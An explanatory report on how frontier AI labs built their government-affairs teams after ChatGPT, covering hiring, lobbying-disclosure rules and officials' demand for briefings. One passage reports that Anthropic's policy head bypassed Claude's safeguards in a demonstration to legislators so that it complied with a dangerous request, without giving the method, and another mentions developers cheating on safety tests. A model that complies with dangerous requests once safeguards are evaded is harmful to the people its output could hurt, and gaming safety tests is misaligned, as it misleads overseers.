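# Government and policy teams at AI labs: how they were built and how they have dealt with officials since 2023

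## What government engagement at an AI lab consists of, and who did it before ChatGPT

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. All three employ staff, often in a department called global affairs, who meet legislators, comment on draft laws, brief civil servants, prepare executives to testify and negotiate partnerships with states. Google, Microsoft and Meta already had large departments for this work, but the independent labs built theirs in a hurry after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022.

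At the start of 2023, the labs had very few people who could answer the many officials with questions. OpenAI's global affairs team then had three members, according to a company figure in Computing's *OpenAI expands lobbying team to shape AI regulation*. By early June its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed AI with at least 100 members of Congress, Vice President Kamala Harris and several cabinet members, according to The New York Times' *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (2023). He had also met the French president, the British prime minister and the president of the European Commission. A lab's inbound demand consists of officials' requests for briefings, testimony, comments on drafts or model demonstrations. Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's head of public policy, said Altman tried to accept as many of these requests as he could.

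Officials requested some of the meetings, but Altman asked for others himself. The New York Times described his activity in Washington as a lobbying blitz that began weeks after ChatGPT came out. What the public record contains depends a good deal on who approached whom.

### Seven jobs that get mixed up

People use these terms loosely, as in Makanju's case. She was head of public policy in June 2023, vice president of global affairs in an interview with TIME later that year, and vice president of government affairs when Computing quoted her in 2024. The terms refer to different jobs, but they overlap in practice, and at a small lab one person may do all of the work.

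Public policy staff form the company's positions on laws and rules and present them to officials. Much of this work is writing. When Britain was preparing its AI safety summit in 2023, for example, Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) set out both the hoped-for benefits of AI, from clean fusion to better education, and the need for guardrails on the next generation of models.

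Government affairs is the lobbying side, meaning contact with officials to influence their decisions. The work depends on knowing people. OpenAI's job advertisement for a *US Congressional Lead, Global Affairs* offered $252,000 to $280,000 plus equity to manage relationships with members of the House and Senate and their staff. It asked for at least eight years' experience and credibility in working with Republicans. A typical task is preparing an executive for a meeting. Google's advertisement for an *Executive Policy Engagement Manager, DeepMind* lists drafting the briefing papers and talking points, briefing the executive beforehand, and helping on the spot.

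Policy research aims to study the effects or governance of AI and only secondarily, if at all, to advance the company's case, though from outside it can look like advocacy because it also produces papers about regulation. At OpenAI, the policy research team, where Miles Brundage was a leading figure, worked on evaluations of dangerous capabilities (tests of whether a model could help someone do serious harm) and on how to govern AI agents that act on their own. Researchers can reach conclusions the company's lobbyists dislike, and how freely they can publish those conclusions depends a lot on where their team is placed in the company.

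Policy planning is harder to see, because most of its output stays inside the company. Foreign ministries have long had planning staffs who think past the current crisis, and their equivalents at a lab work out what the company should want before anyone asks. They might decide, for example, which models a licensing law should cover before a senator asks the chief executive. According to The Org's *David Robinson*, a short career profile, Robinson started this work at OpenAI in May 2023, after consulting for the White House science office and co-founding Upturn, an organization in Washington.

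Policy communications staff explain the company's policy positions to the press and the public, for example when a reporter asks why it opposes a bill. By March 2024, one person led this work at OpenAI. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) first described the role as supporting both policy and corporate communications, then corrected this, which suggests that even reporters who cover these departments find it hard to tell them apart.

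National partnerships are agreements in which a lab helps a government adopt AI. At Google DeepMind, the policy team runs the program. Ditchley's *Owen Larter*, a biography of DeepMind's head of frontier policy, credits his team with partnerships that speed up the use of AI in public services and strategic industries, and with shaping regulation in the United States, Britain and the EU. The same team therefore helps governments use AI and tries to influence how they regulate it. That need not be improper, and an official who has used the systems may well write better rules, but the two roles are bound to affect each other.

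AI labs sell to governments under contract. In April 2026, for example, Google made a deal with the Pentagon that lets the military use Google's technology. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that several employees had publicly resigned over the deal. Sales staff and lobbyists usually report to different managers, but under US law, talking to a senior official about the award of a federal contract can count as lobbying.

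### Where "global affairs" came from

The global affairs title came to the AI labs from the big internet companies, where it spread in 2018, first at Google and a few months later elsewhere. Soon after the European Commission fined Google $5 billion over Android in July of that year, the company promoted its general counsel, Kent Walker, to senior vice president of global affairs. According to 9to5Google, he would oversee the policy, legal, and trust and safety teams as well as the company's philanthropy. Walker was also to be more visible to governments. General Counsel News' *Google Just Promoted Its Top Lawyer to Run Global Affairs*, drawing on a CNBC report, compared the position to Eric Schmidt's former role as Google's executive chairman and to Brad Smith's at Microsoft.

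Facebook followed in October, appointing Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister, as vice president of global affairs and communications (Bach, 2018, *Who Is Nick Clegg, Facebook's New Head of Global Affairs?*). Google had chosen its own top lawyer, who had helped with its AI principles after an outcry over a Pentagon drone project, while Facebook hired an outside politician whom foreign ministers would already know. Both men later became presidents of global affairs. When Clegg left Meta (formerly Facebook) in 2025, he was succeeded by Joel Kaplan, who had been a deputy chief of staff in George W. Bush's White House.

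Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and a lawyer by training, had represented the company to governments for years before ChatGPT, with the support of its legal and corporate affairs department.

The difference between these companies and the new labs showed in whom they sent to the White House in July 2023, when seven companies announced commitments on AI safety. *White House, Tech Leaders Agree on Safe AI Practices* (Yao, 2023) reports that Google and Meta sent their presidents of global affairs and Microsoft sent Smith. Anthropic and Inflection, a start-up, sent their chief executives, and OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman, an engineer. Part of the reason is that a start-up's chief executive gains more from being photographed with the president than Google's does. But Google and Meta also had senior executives whose whole job was dealing with governments.

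Google DeepMind is unusual among frontier labs because it sits inside a company that already had a global affairs department. It has also had its own policy staff. Stanford's *Tom Lue*, a biography of the lab's vice president of frontier AI global affairs, puts its legal, public policy, and frontier safety and governance teams under Lue, a smaller version of the arrangement Walker runs for all of Google. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was moving a responsibility team of roughly 90 people from DeepMind to the company-wide global affairs organization. Some staff feared that working closer to the lobbyists would make the team less independent and less able to spot risks in new models. The report appeared just before the move, so it cannot show whether those fears were justified.

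### The independent labs before ChatGPT

OpenAI had people working on policy before ChatGPT. The best known was Jack Clark, a former technology journalist who became its policy director. In June 2019 he testified to the House Intelligence Committee about deepfakes. That year he also helped explain to the press that OpenAI was releasing the language model GPT-2 in stages because it feared misuse. His job combined public policy, communications and research, which a larger company would have kept separate. Clark left at the end of 2020 and co-founded Anthropic, where he again took charge of policy.

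Makanju joined OpenAI in September 2021. She had advised Joe Biden on policy when he was vice president, and had held jobs at the United Nations, NATO and Facebook, where she worked on election integrity. She told TIME that OpenAI had gone to regulators from the beginning, told them where it thought the technology was heading and offered to be a technical partner. At least one episode supports the company's account. In 2021, when OpenAI released DALL-E, which makes images from written descriptions, it sent its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to show the system to lawmakers.

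OpenAI's interest in regulation also predated its policy team. Altman had written in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, that governments should regulate the most powerful AI. Makanju told The New York Times that the 2018 mission statement, with its priority on safety, implied a role for regulators. OpenAI lacked staff and a sizable audience. A handful of people could manage demonstrations by the chief scientist to get the attention of legislators who had little reason to think about AI. That staff was too small for the period after ChatGPT, when legislators were calling them.

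Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, supplied some of the missing capacity. Smith told The New York Times that he and Altman commented on drafts of each other's memos and blog posts, and that the two companies coordinated their messages before a White House meeting in May 2023. Chan Park, who joined OpenAI in October 2023 as its first in-house lobbyist, had been Microsoft's senior director of congressional affairs, Bloomberg Law reported. Makanju had come from Facebook, so OpenAI was to a fair extent hiring from the departments that older companies had built.

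### What the public registers count and leave out

Outsiders who want to know how much of this contact takes place usually consult lobbying registers. The two most relevant here are the US federal register and the EU's, and each leaves out much of what labs do.

The American lobbying rules work in two steps, and the first is to decide whether a communication counts as a lobbying contact. The U.S. Code defines a lobbying contact as a spoken or written communication, on a client's behalf, to a covered official about federal legislation, regulation, policy or programs, including contracts. Covered officials are members of Congress and their staff, the president and vice president, everyone in the president's executive office, the holders of top executive posts, senior military officers and political appointees in policy jobs. State officials and most career civil servants are not covered. The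 exclusion of state officials has grown more important. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) reports that OpenAI's global affairs team added three people for state policy in September 2026. Their contacts with state legislators fall outside the federal lobbying register.

The law lists nineteen exceptions, including testimony to a congressional committee, comments in reply to an agency's public notice, speeches and articles. Written answers to an official's request for specific information are also exempt, but spoken answers are not.

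The second step is to check whether the person is a lobbyist, meaning someone whose paid work includes more than one lobbying contact and who spends at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying, including preparation and background research, over a three-month period. A company has to register its own staff only if at least one employee meets that test and its lobbying expenses exceed a threshold (originally $10,000 a quarter, adjusted for inflation). A quarter has about 65 working days, so a chief executive could spend twelve full days preparing for and holding meetings with senators and still not legally be a lobbyist.

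Altman's trip to Washington in mid-May 2023 shows how the lobbying disclosure rules apply in practice. One evening he demonstrated ChatGPT to 60 House members over dinner for two and a half hours. The next day he testified in the Senate for three hours, briefed the Senate Intelligence Committee, and attended a dinner that Senator Mark Warner gave for more than a dozen colleagues. The testimony is exempt. Any talk of possible AI laws at the dinners or the briefing would count as lobbying contact, but it would appear in the register only if Altman or a colleague passed the 20 percent test. OpenAI disclosed no federal lobbying before the fourth quarter of 2023, according to Bloomberg Law. The rules allow for this, so it isn't evidence of a breach, but anyone relying on the filings would have missed the months in which Altman made his reputation in Congress.

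European rules start from a much wider definition. The European Union's *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021* (2021), which governs the Transparency Register, covers any activity that aims to influence EU policy or decisions, including consultation responses, position papers, conferences and commissioned research. Article 4 excludes, among other things, replies to direct and specific requests for facts, data or expertise, spontaneous meetings, and purely private or social meetings. The Secretariat of the Transparency Register (2025) gives much the same list in its slides for lobbyists.

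| Activity | US federal rules | EU register |
|---|---|---|
| Testimony at a legislative hearing | Exempt | Counts as participation in a hearing |
| Reply to a public consultation | Exempt | Counts |
| Written facts that an official asked for | Exempt | Exempt |
| Spoken briefing that an official asked for | A contact if it concerns law or policy, but visible only if the 20 percent test brings in a lobbyist | Exempt if it supplies only the requested facts or expertise |
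| Chief executive's dinner with legislators | Same as for the briefing | Exempt if purely private or social |

Enforcement of the EU register is also weak. The register is an agreement among institutions, not legislation. The European Court of Auditors' *EU Transparency Register provides useful but limited information on lobbying activities* (2024) concluded that the institutions require registration only for certain activities and for meetings with their most senior staff, and that their main sanction is to remove a lobbyist from the list. In 2022, the equivalent of ten full-time staff managed more than 12,000 entries. Not all members of the European Parliament had to publish their scheduled meetings with lobbyists until November 1, 2023, after the Parliament had voted on its version of the AI Act.

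In both systems, much depends on whether the official asked first. Often only the people in the room know who did, and a company that has made itself the obvious source of expertise will be asked. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament then at Stanford, told The New York Times of Altman, "He's not only an expert, he's a stakeholder." Schaake noted that the licensing and testing rules he proposed could favor established companies like his own. Critics call this danger regulatory capture, meaning a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. Proving it requires showing that the contact changed the policy and that the change left the public worse off, so a long list of meetings is not enough.

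### The wave of 2023

In January 2023 Altman previewed GPT-4 to members of Congress at a breakfast in Washington. OpenAI released the model in March, and at the end of that month Italy's data protection authority ordered a halt to ChatGPT there, which lasted about four weeks. Early in May Harris met with the chief executives of OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic at the White House, and on May 16 Altman testified in the Senate. Around the same time, he toured 17 cities on four continents. On June 14 the European Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act, which included new duties for makers of general-purpose models. On July 21 President Biden announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, and five days later OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety practices. Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30.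 Britain held a summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, and EU negotiators reached a political agreement on the AI Act on December 8.

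## OpenAI's policy team grows from three people to thirty-five

OpenAI had three people in global affairs at the start of 2023 and 35 by June 2024, and it aimed to have 50 by the end of that year, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI expands lobbying team to influence regulation* (2024). In early June 2023, The New York Times described Makanju as the leader of five policy experts.

OpenAI's policy team added about two people in the first five months of 2023, when demand for its time was rising fastest, and about 30 in the next twelve months. Growing from 35 to 50 in the second half of 2024 would have taken two or three hires a month, about the same pace.

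These counts may not measure the same thing. "Policy experts" is a narrower label than "global affairs", which at OpenAI also includes partnerships. Not all 35 were lobbyists, although Awesome Capital's blog post *OpenAI Expands Lobbying Army To Influence Regulation* (2024), which quotes the newspaper at length, treats them that way. At the end of 2023 only one OpenAI employee, Chan Park, was a registered lobbyist, according to Bloomberg Law. The 35 presumably leave out lobbyists at outside firms. *AI Lobby Expands*, an article based on data from OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in American politics, puts their number at 15 in the first half of 2024.

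It is unclear whether OpenAI reached 50 on time. The nearest figure covers only Washington. Shortly before Donald Trump returned to the White House, the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI expands DC numbers as they expect friendlier reception by Trump administration* put the policy team there at 12, three times its earlier size. The new hires included two former aides to the Republican senator Lindsey Graham and two officials from the Biden administration's office for semiconductor subsidies. If all eight joined after June, they would make up about half of the 15 people OpenAI still needed, which makes 50 plausible, but hiring in other countries could have been faster or slower. By July 2025 OpenAI had about 30 people in Washington, according to the Washington D.C. Economic Partnership's *Capital Insights* (2025), but that number covers all its staff in the city, not just the policy team.

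### "Nobody who could pick up the phone"

David Robinson, then OpenAI's head of policy planning, told the Financial Times that three people handled public policy when ChatGPT had 100 million users. Somebody senior would want a conversation, he said, and "there was nobody who could pick up the phone." PYMNTS's *OpenAI Bolsters Lobbying Arm Amid Regulatory Pressure* includes a longer version of the quotation.

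The Org dates Robinson's arrival to May 2023. If he was one of two people who joined at about that time, the team could have grown from three in May to five in early June. That would also mean the company added no one to the team during GPT-4's release, the Italian ban and the first White House meeting. Otherwise, Robinson was repeating what colleagues had told him about the months before. Either way, the team was short of people, since the newspaper's count of five was made at the time and doesn't depend on anyone's memory.

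The story suited OpenAI in June 2024. Robinson was explaining why the company wanted more people to deal with governments, and needing to answer incoming calls is a more sympathetic reason than wanting to change a bill. He has less reason to flatter the company now, since he later moved to safety work and resigned in the autumn of 2026, saying that OpenAI's culture was broken. But the complaints in NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI's Latest Safety Lead Exit* are about releasing models first and fixing problems afterward, and have no bearing on how busy the policy team was in 2023.

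Unanswered calls affected OpenAI as well as the callers, because an official who couldn't reach the company in the spring of 2023 could still reach Google or Microsoft, which had their own views on what the rules should be.

### An illustrative month for a team of five

A rough calculation shows how quickly five people run out of time. The inputs are illustrative guesses, not figures from OpenAI.

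Suppose each of the team's five members works 160 hours a month, or 800 hours in total. Recruiting, advising colleagues on products and keeping up with draft laws might take 300 of those hours, leaving 500 for dealing with officials. Suppose also that one briefing takes eight staff hours: three for preparation, one for travel, two for a one-hour meeting that two people attend, and two for answering the official's follow-up questions.

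| Request | Number in the month | Staff hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing for an official or legislator | 40 | 8 | 320 |
| Written comments on a draft law or rule | 4 | 40 | 160 |
| Preparing an executive for a hearing | 1 | 120 | 120 |
| Arranging one city on a foreign tour | 5 | 30 | 150 |
| All requests | | | 750 |

The team has 500 hours for work that needs 750. The hearing has a set date, the written comments have a deadline, and the tour has to fit around a prime minister's full diary, so these come first and take 430 hours. The remaining 70 hours are enough for eight briefings, so 32 of the 40 officials have to wait or do without.

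A sensible team would give the eight places to committee chairs and ministers. The legislative aide drafting the definitions in a bill, the technical staff at a regulator and the digital ministry of a small country would have to wait, even though people in those jobs often write the text that the chairs and ministers later approve.

The result doesn't depend much on the guess about briefings. At four hours each, the team could manage 17 of the 40. It would get through most of them only if each took about two hours, which would leave almost no time to prepare. Three people with the same share of their time free would have 300 hours, too few even for the hearing, the comments and the tour. Thirty-five people would have 3,500, more than four times what this month requires, although a team of that size with staff in several countries would also get more requests.

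The same arithmetic helps explain why Altman became the company's main channel to governments. Briefing 60 House members one at a time would take 480 of the 500 hours the five staff had in a month. Altman met 60 members at a single dinner in May 2023. Even if staff spent 40 hours preparing for it, that was a twelfth of the time. His own hours didn't come out of the team's 500, and he could say what the company would do, which a policy adviser usually can't. He also wanted these meetings, so he would have gone to them even with a larger staff.

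The chief executive could persuade a room that the technology mattered, but OpenAI still needed staff to read draft bills. A dinner for 60 people leaves each guest very little time to ask about the bill they are working on, and any questions they send the next morning go to the same five employees.

### Washington hires and hired firms

OpenAI started building its permanent Washington operation in the autumn of 2023, when Park took charge of policy and partnerships for the United States and Canada. At a 2026 event, Park recalled joining when "it was just a handful of us here in D.C." (quoted in the Washington D.C. Economic Partnership's *Capital Insights*, 2026). The staff were working out of a WeWork shared office and were about to move into their own space.

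OpenAI could add people faster by hiring outside firms than by recruiting staff. The law firm DLA Piper began lobbying for the company in October 2023. Akin Gump, one of Washington's largest lobbying firms, followed on November 21, during the crisis in which OpenAI's board fired Altman and then took him back. The crisis may not have prompted the contract, since companies normally spend weeks choosing a firm.

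Akin Gump's *Lobbying Registration* (2023) lists four lobbyists for OpenAI, three of whom disclosed recent senior government jobs, as American law requires. Ed Pagano had been chief of staff to Senator Patrick Leahy and then the Obama White House's liaison to the Senate. Reginald Babin had been chief counsel to Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, until 2022. Casey Higgins had advised House Speaker Paul Ryan on policy and trade, which gave a mostly Democratic group a link to Republicans.

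Babin was a particularly useful choice because, as Schumer's former chief counsel, he would know whom the senator's office listened to and in what order it did things. Schumer was leading the Senate's work on AI legislation, and Makanju had told TIME that year that Schumer's approach of learning as much as possible before proposing anything made "a ton of sense". It is almost impossible to tell from the form what OpenAI wanted. Under specific lobbying issues, Akin Gump wrote only "Legislation and regulation related to artificial intelligence," which would cover seeking a strict licensing law as well as trying to defeat one.

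Even the number of lobbyists is uncertain. *AI Lobby Expands*, which uses OpenSecrets data, lists three contract lobbyists for OpenAI in 2023, but Akin Gump alone registered four that December. Perhaps one of the four did no reportable work before the year ended. A change of one or two people between years could reflect this kind of discrepancy, but the rise to 15 in the first half of 2024 is too large for that.

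Several of the next appointments focused on Washington. In March 2024 the law firm Hogan Lovells disclosed that Norm Coleman, a former Republican senator, was lobbying for OpenAI, according to Computing. That month Axios reported that OpenAI had hired Liz Bourgeois, who had worked for the Treasury and Meta, as its first communications employee in the city. In late April, Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Maker Enlists Humans to Win Over Fans in D.C. and Beyond* (2024) reported that the company was expanding its lobbying, policy and messaging teams to shape the rules and win people over to its products. Chris Lehane, a political strategist who would later run the department, joined the same week.

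### Where the other posts went

By June 2024 OpenAI had global affairs staff in Belgium, Ireland, the United Kingdom, France, India, Singapore and Brazil as well as the United States. The Financial Times called the department the company's most international unit and said its staff were in these countries because AI legislation was most advanced there.

That explanation works well for Belgium, where the EU's main institutions sit, and reasonably well for France, whose government has a vote on EU laws, and for Brazil, where the Senate was working on an AI bill. It works less well elsewhere. In mid-2024 India had no general AI law, Singapore relied mostly on voluntary guidance, and the British government had chosen to hold off on a broad statute. Ireland mattered mainly for data protection, because many American technology companies have their European headquarters there and answer to the Irish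 regulator.

In April 2024, OpenAI hired Pragya Misra, its first employee in India, to lead public policy and partnerships (Phartiyal, 2024, *OpenAI makes first India hire*). Misra had run public affairs at Truecaller, a Swedish caller-identification company that counts India among its biggest markets. Before that, she worked at Meta, where she led WhatsApp's 2018 campaign against misinformation. OpenAI hired her while India was voting in a national election, so she would be in place when the new government took office.

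OpenAI therefore had someone to talk to the Indian government before it had a local sales force or engineers. Altman had met Prime Minister Narendra Modi on a short visit the year before, but a ministry may take years to write a set of rules. India mattered commercially because it has 1.4 billion people and was an early adopter of ChatGPT, but its regulators have a record of protecting local firms from foreign ones. Misra's title covered both policy and partnerships, which at this stage meant discussing regulation with officials and looking for ways they could use ChatGPT.

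An employee who lives where a government is based helps a team of five in ways that extra staff in San Francisco wouldn't. Much of the work of a briefing is preparation, and someone who follows one government every day has already done most of it. They also hear about drafts before publication, when comments are easy to make and easy to accept. Companies have kept representatives in Brussels and Washington for decades for these reasons. Critics watch such posts closely because early conversations, unlike public consultations, don't give everyone the same deadline.

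### What OpenAI told applicants about the work

OpenAI's job advertisements describe the team's routine work in more detail than its interviews do. The congressional lead it advertised for would work on strategy and policy documents, prepare the company's leaders for meetings with officials, and speak for the company in public and private. The lead would also help with hearings and briefings and bring in civil society groups and industry partners on matters before Congress. OpenAI wanted someone with experience of the Commerce, Judiciary or Appropriations committees. The first two handle most technology bills, and the third decides what agencies can spend, including on testing AI or buying it.

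According to the advertisement, global affairs staff were also to make sure that "insights from policymakers inform our work". If that happens, a senator's worry about election deepfakes might reach the people who decide what an image generator is allowed to produce. Outsiders can seldom check whether it does, because such conversations leave no public record.

In its undated advertisement for a congressional role, OpenAI said its staff sought to "further regulation, industry standards, and safe and beneficial development of AI tools". In *US Executive Branch Lead, Global Affairs*, an advertisement open to applicants in the spring of 2026, it said instead that they "seek to shape policy so that it aligns with and supports our mission". The rest of the paragraph is nearly identical in both. The change may mean little, since a recruiter may have tidied a sentence, but the newer wording describes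 ordinary lobbying more accurately and no longer commits the department to favoring regulation.

### The "technical partner" and the lobbyist

Makanju offered to be a technical partner to regulators. She told TIME that officials would "create the rules and infrastructure" and OpenAI would help them understand the technology well enough to do it. She said she had tried to be as collaborative as possible since taking the job.

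There is a good case for AI labs partnering with officials to teach them about the technology. In 2023 the labs knew things about their unreleased models that no ministry could find out alone, and a legislator who has seen a system work is less likely to write a rule that makes no sense. The partnership also helped OpenAI, because an official who has learned the subject from a company will tend to call that company again. Makanju told the Financial Times that the social media years had left people distrustful of Silicon Valley and that they were seeing AI "with the same lens". Her team spent a lot of time explaining that AI was different and needed different rules.

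A company that acts as a technical partner to officials chooses what to teach them, and OpenAI had a stake in the answers. It had argued in Brussels that some of its models should not count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. When TIME asked why anyone should believe the company's calls for regulation were sincere, Makanju replied that regulation was essential to its mission. In 2024 she told the Financial Times that OpenAI was not out to quash regulation, "because we don't have a goal of maximizing profit". That defense depended on the company's structure, in which a nonprofit controlled the business. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to restructure as a for-profit company. Its promise of good faith may have been sincere, but officials could no longer take the structure as a guarantee of it.

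Robinson described the aim in terms that left more room for the company's interests. He told the Financial Times that the team wanted laws that "let us innovate and bring beneficial technology to people" and that also led to a world where the technology was safe. Nearly every lab would agree with that aim, but disagreements start when a particular rule makes a product safer and slower to release.

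Someone who had worked directly with OpenAI on legislation made a different criticism in the same report. This person said the company had at first recruited specialists and people deeply involved in AI policy, but was now hiring "run-of-the-mill tech lobbyists" who wanted to influence legislators as the big technology companies had done for more than a decade. This is one anonymous opinion, from someone who may have had a quarrel with OpenAI over a bill, but readers can check it against the people OpenAI hired.

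The record mostly supports the critic. Robinson, one of the earlier hires, had studied algorithmic decision-making at Cornell. Park, Misra and Bourgeois, who joined the following year, had all done policy, lobbying or communications work at large technology companies. In April 2026, Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Lobbying Hires Show Industry's All-Out Influence Approach* reported recruits from Meta, TikTok and Google, and Jessica Schumer, one of the state policy staff Axios named that September, came from Amazon. But the early team was less purely academic than the criticism implies, because Makanju had come from Facebook in 2021. Some later hires were also specialists, such as the two from the semiconductor subsidy office, but in industrial policy rather than AI safety.

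OpenAI also had a sound reason to want lobbyists. Most of the hours in the illustrative month go to finding out what an official needs, arranging the meeting and following up, and a good congressional aide does all that better than a researcher who studies model evaluations. But when the official asks a hard technical question, such as how a developer could cheat on a safety test, a generalist has to take it back to the office, and the answer depends on how well the policy staff and the researchers work together.

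Former insiders disagree with the company about that. Lapowsky interviewed 18 people for *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, many of them anonymously, including former employees and officials. One former employee remembered the staff before 2024 as high-minded intellectuals who took the company's mission seriously. A former Biden administration official called Makanju "a straight shooter" who cared about AI safety. An official from the Obama years gave a slightly less idealistic account, recalling that Makanju had been trying to get OpenAI an audience and have people see it as constructive. All of them were speaking in 2026, after a much more combative period, which probably makes the earlier one look gentler than it was.

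In August 2024 Lehane replaced Makanju as head of the policy team. According to the former employee, Makanju did not choose the move, and her new role was less prominent. OpenAI would not comment on personnel. The former employee also described a growing divide between the researchers and the policy staff. Miles Brundage, the leading figure in policy research, left in October, writing that limits on what he could publish had "become too much". Bourgeois, speaking for the company, told Lapowsky that OpenAI greatly valued technical input and still relied on it to form its policy positions.

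Makanju's practice of letting policymakers try OpenAI's tools outlasted her time in charge. When OpenAI planned its first proper Washington office in 2025, it included a room called the Workshop where policymakers could use the tools and sometimes see products early (Albergotti, 2025). Lehane said of the idea that "our technology is our best advocate, our best educator, our best lobbyist".

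## Anthropic's small policy team tries to answer every request

Jack Clark, who ran policy at Anthropic, also demonstrated his company's technology to officials, but he wrote in March 2023 that he broke the system whenever he did so. When he showed Claude to the Congressional AI Caucus, a group of legislators who follow AI, he got around its safeguards, and it complied with a dangerous request. He wanted them to see how loose some of the safety measures on language models still were.

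Clark was replying to a reader on a web forum. Anthropic had just published *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a statement of why the company exists, and the reader had pointed out that it didn't mention policy. Clark, who was unwell, answered through a colleague that the post was already long and he couldn't find a natural place for the subject. He was writing informally, so he had less reason to choose his words carefully than Makanju and Robinson had when they spoke to reporters about OpenAI.

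Clark's team taught policymakers how AI systems change as developers make them larger, pressed for a few specific proposals, and answered officials' requests. Those requests had jumped since the launch of ChatGPT and were taking up a growing share of the team's time.

### Teaching officials and asking for tests

The teaching drew on *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a 2022 paper that Clark had largely written with Deep Ganguli of the company's Societal Impacts research team. Developers can predict fairly well that a larger model trained on more text will be better overall, but not which particular skills it will pick up. After OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, for example, outside users discovered that it could do some basic programming. Because developers don't know everything a model can do until people have tried it, they can't list all its dangers in advance. Clark's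 proposals followed from this and were mostly about testing.

Clark had already made the case to the Senate Commerce Committee on September 29, 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2022), he asked Congress to support more testing by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards. He gave facial recognition as an example. A study called Gender Shades had found that commercial face recognition systems were biased, and NIST then expanded its existing test of such systems with finer-grained checks of how well they worked for different groups of people. Clark suggested that NIST could send out fact-finding teams to learn where other kinds of AI lacked good tests, and then write those tests. He told the senators that Anthropic tried to use every outside test that existed and "really can't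 get enough of them".

He also supported the National AI Research Resource, a proposed public computing facility for academics. Universities ran most of the large AI experiments from the 1960s until about 2010. Since then, the computing power used in the largest experiments had grown more than 300,000-fold, and companies were running nearly all of them. Clark argued that academics with enough computing power could help check the newest systems for safety and so hold companies to account.

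Clark disclosed in a footnote that one of Anthropic's models had written all but a few words of the testimony's conclusion, in which he asked the senators for money to test AI.

Neither proposal would have restricted what Anthropic could build. In *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (April 2023), Anthropic argued that regulators need ways to measure a system's risks before they can regulate it effectively. It asked for $15 million for NIST's work on AI, according to VentureBeat's *As AI risk grows, Anthropic calls for NIST funding boost* (2023). Google pledged far more to Anthropic the same year, up to $2 billion.

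Clark repeated himself on purpose. In *Spicy takes about AI policy* (2022), a series of short posts, he wrote that he had gained a decent amount of influence simply by turning up and working on measurement and monitoring for several years. He found this both fun and frightening. He spent about 30 percent of his time turning data from research papers into graphs, which he thought was the best way to change policy. He also thought a proposal went nowhere unless someone had worked out which agency would own it and how it would be funded long term.

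By 2024 he had made this a principle, writing in *GPT2 five years on* that it was better to push a couple of ideas that would be good in any future than to design policies for one particular future. He had also come to distrust several ideas popular with people worried about AI, including licenses for developers, because he thought governments rarely give up a power once they have it. He was still confident in one idea, measuring what AI systems could do.

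### Meeting everyone who asked

Clark said the team would "basically ignore hierarchy" and try to satisfy every request, no matter how important the person, organization or country was. He added "at this stage", so he probably didn't expect the approach to last.

His reasons were that Anthropic had good information and was well placed to share it, and that he expected policymakers, as the stakes rose, to listen more to labs that "'showed up' for them before it was strategic to do so".

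Giving officials good information is a reason to answer them, but not obviously a reason to ignore rank, since a team that wants its information to do the most good might start with the people who write the laws. Building trust is a better reason to ignore rank. Junior aides get promoted, and small countries get a vote in international bodies. Meeting a committee chair also proves little about a company's motives, because every company wants that meeting. Spending an afternoon with a small country's digital ministry is harder to explain as lobbying, and it earns trust because the company gives up staff time to do it.

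The staff time needed to answer every request depends on how many arrive. Anthropic did not publish the size of its policy team in 2023. In 2022 two of its staff, Clark and Jared Mueller, helped outside researchers write *Future of compute review* (Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, 2022), a submission to a British government review. For illustration, suppose the team had three people. Under the assumptions used for OpenAI's team of five, they would together have 300 hours a month for dealing with officials, and each briefing would take eight hours.

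| Requests in the month | Hours to meet everyone | Hours left for teaching and proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 220 |
| 20 | 160 | 140 |
| 30 | 240 | 60 |
| 40 | 320 | None, and three officials go without |

With ten requests a month, following the rule takes about a quarter of the team's time. With thirty, the team has time left for one set of written comments and little else. At forty, it can no longer meet everyone. If it still refuses to rank people, the meetings will go to those who ask first or most often, who are usually people with staff who already know whom to call.

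A team that answers every request lets the people asking set its agenda. Clark had complained in 2022 that many companies' AI policy teams were a second line of "brand defense" after public relations, and that much of their work was reacting to things that looked bad instead of to real problems. His own team was now mostly reacting too, though to officials' questions rather than bad press. Clark had decided what he wanted before the calls came, which protected the team to some extent, because an official who called about chatbots could also hear about NIST.

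Anthropic could handle more requests by reusing material. If slides and background papers cut the work on each briefing to four hours, the same three people could handle forty requests in 160 hours. In 2026 Anthropic advertised for a policy specialist to build shared libraries of material for the staff dealing with federal, state and foreign governments, and to write plans for events that required the company to respond in days instead of weeks.

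The founders also did some of the policy work. Clark attended one of the Senate's private AI forums in September 2023. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, gave evidence at another that December, on risk and "doomsday scenarios" (Kaplan, 2023, *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*). On February 6, 2024, Clark testified to the House science committee about how American researchers could keep their lead in AI (Clark, 2024, *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*). Founders could answer technical questions on the spot, but trips to Washington took them away from research.

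### Advice from a company that expects something back

Clark wrote that the team aimed to give impartial advice, including facts unfavorable to Anthropic, such as the serious safety problems of large models. On a visit to Washington in January 2024, he told Axios that "we generally want to be quite honest brokers". He said he was uneasy that his company knew so much more about the technology than lawmakers did, and he wanted them to see why the government should develop and understand it for itself.

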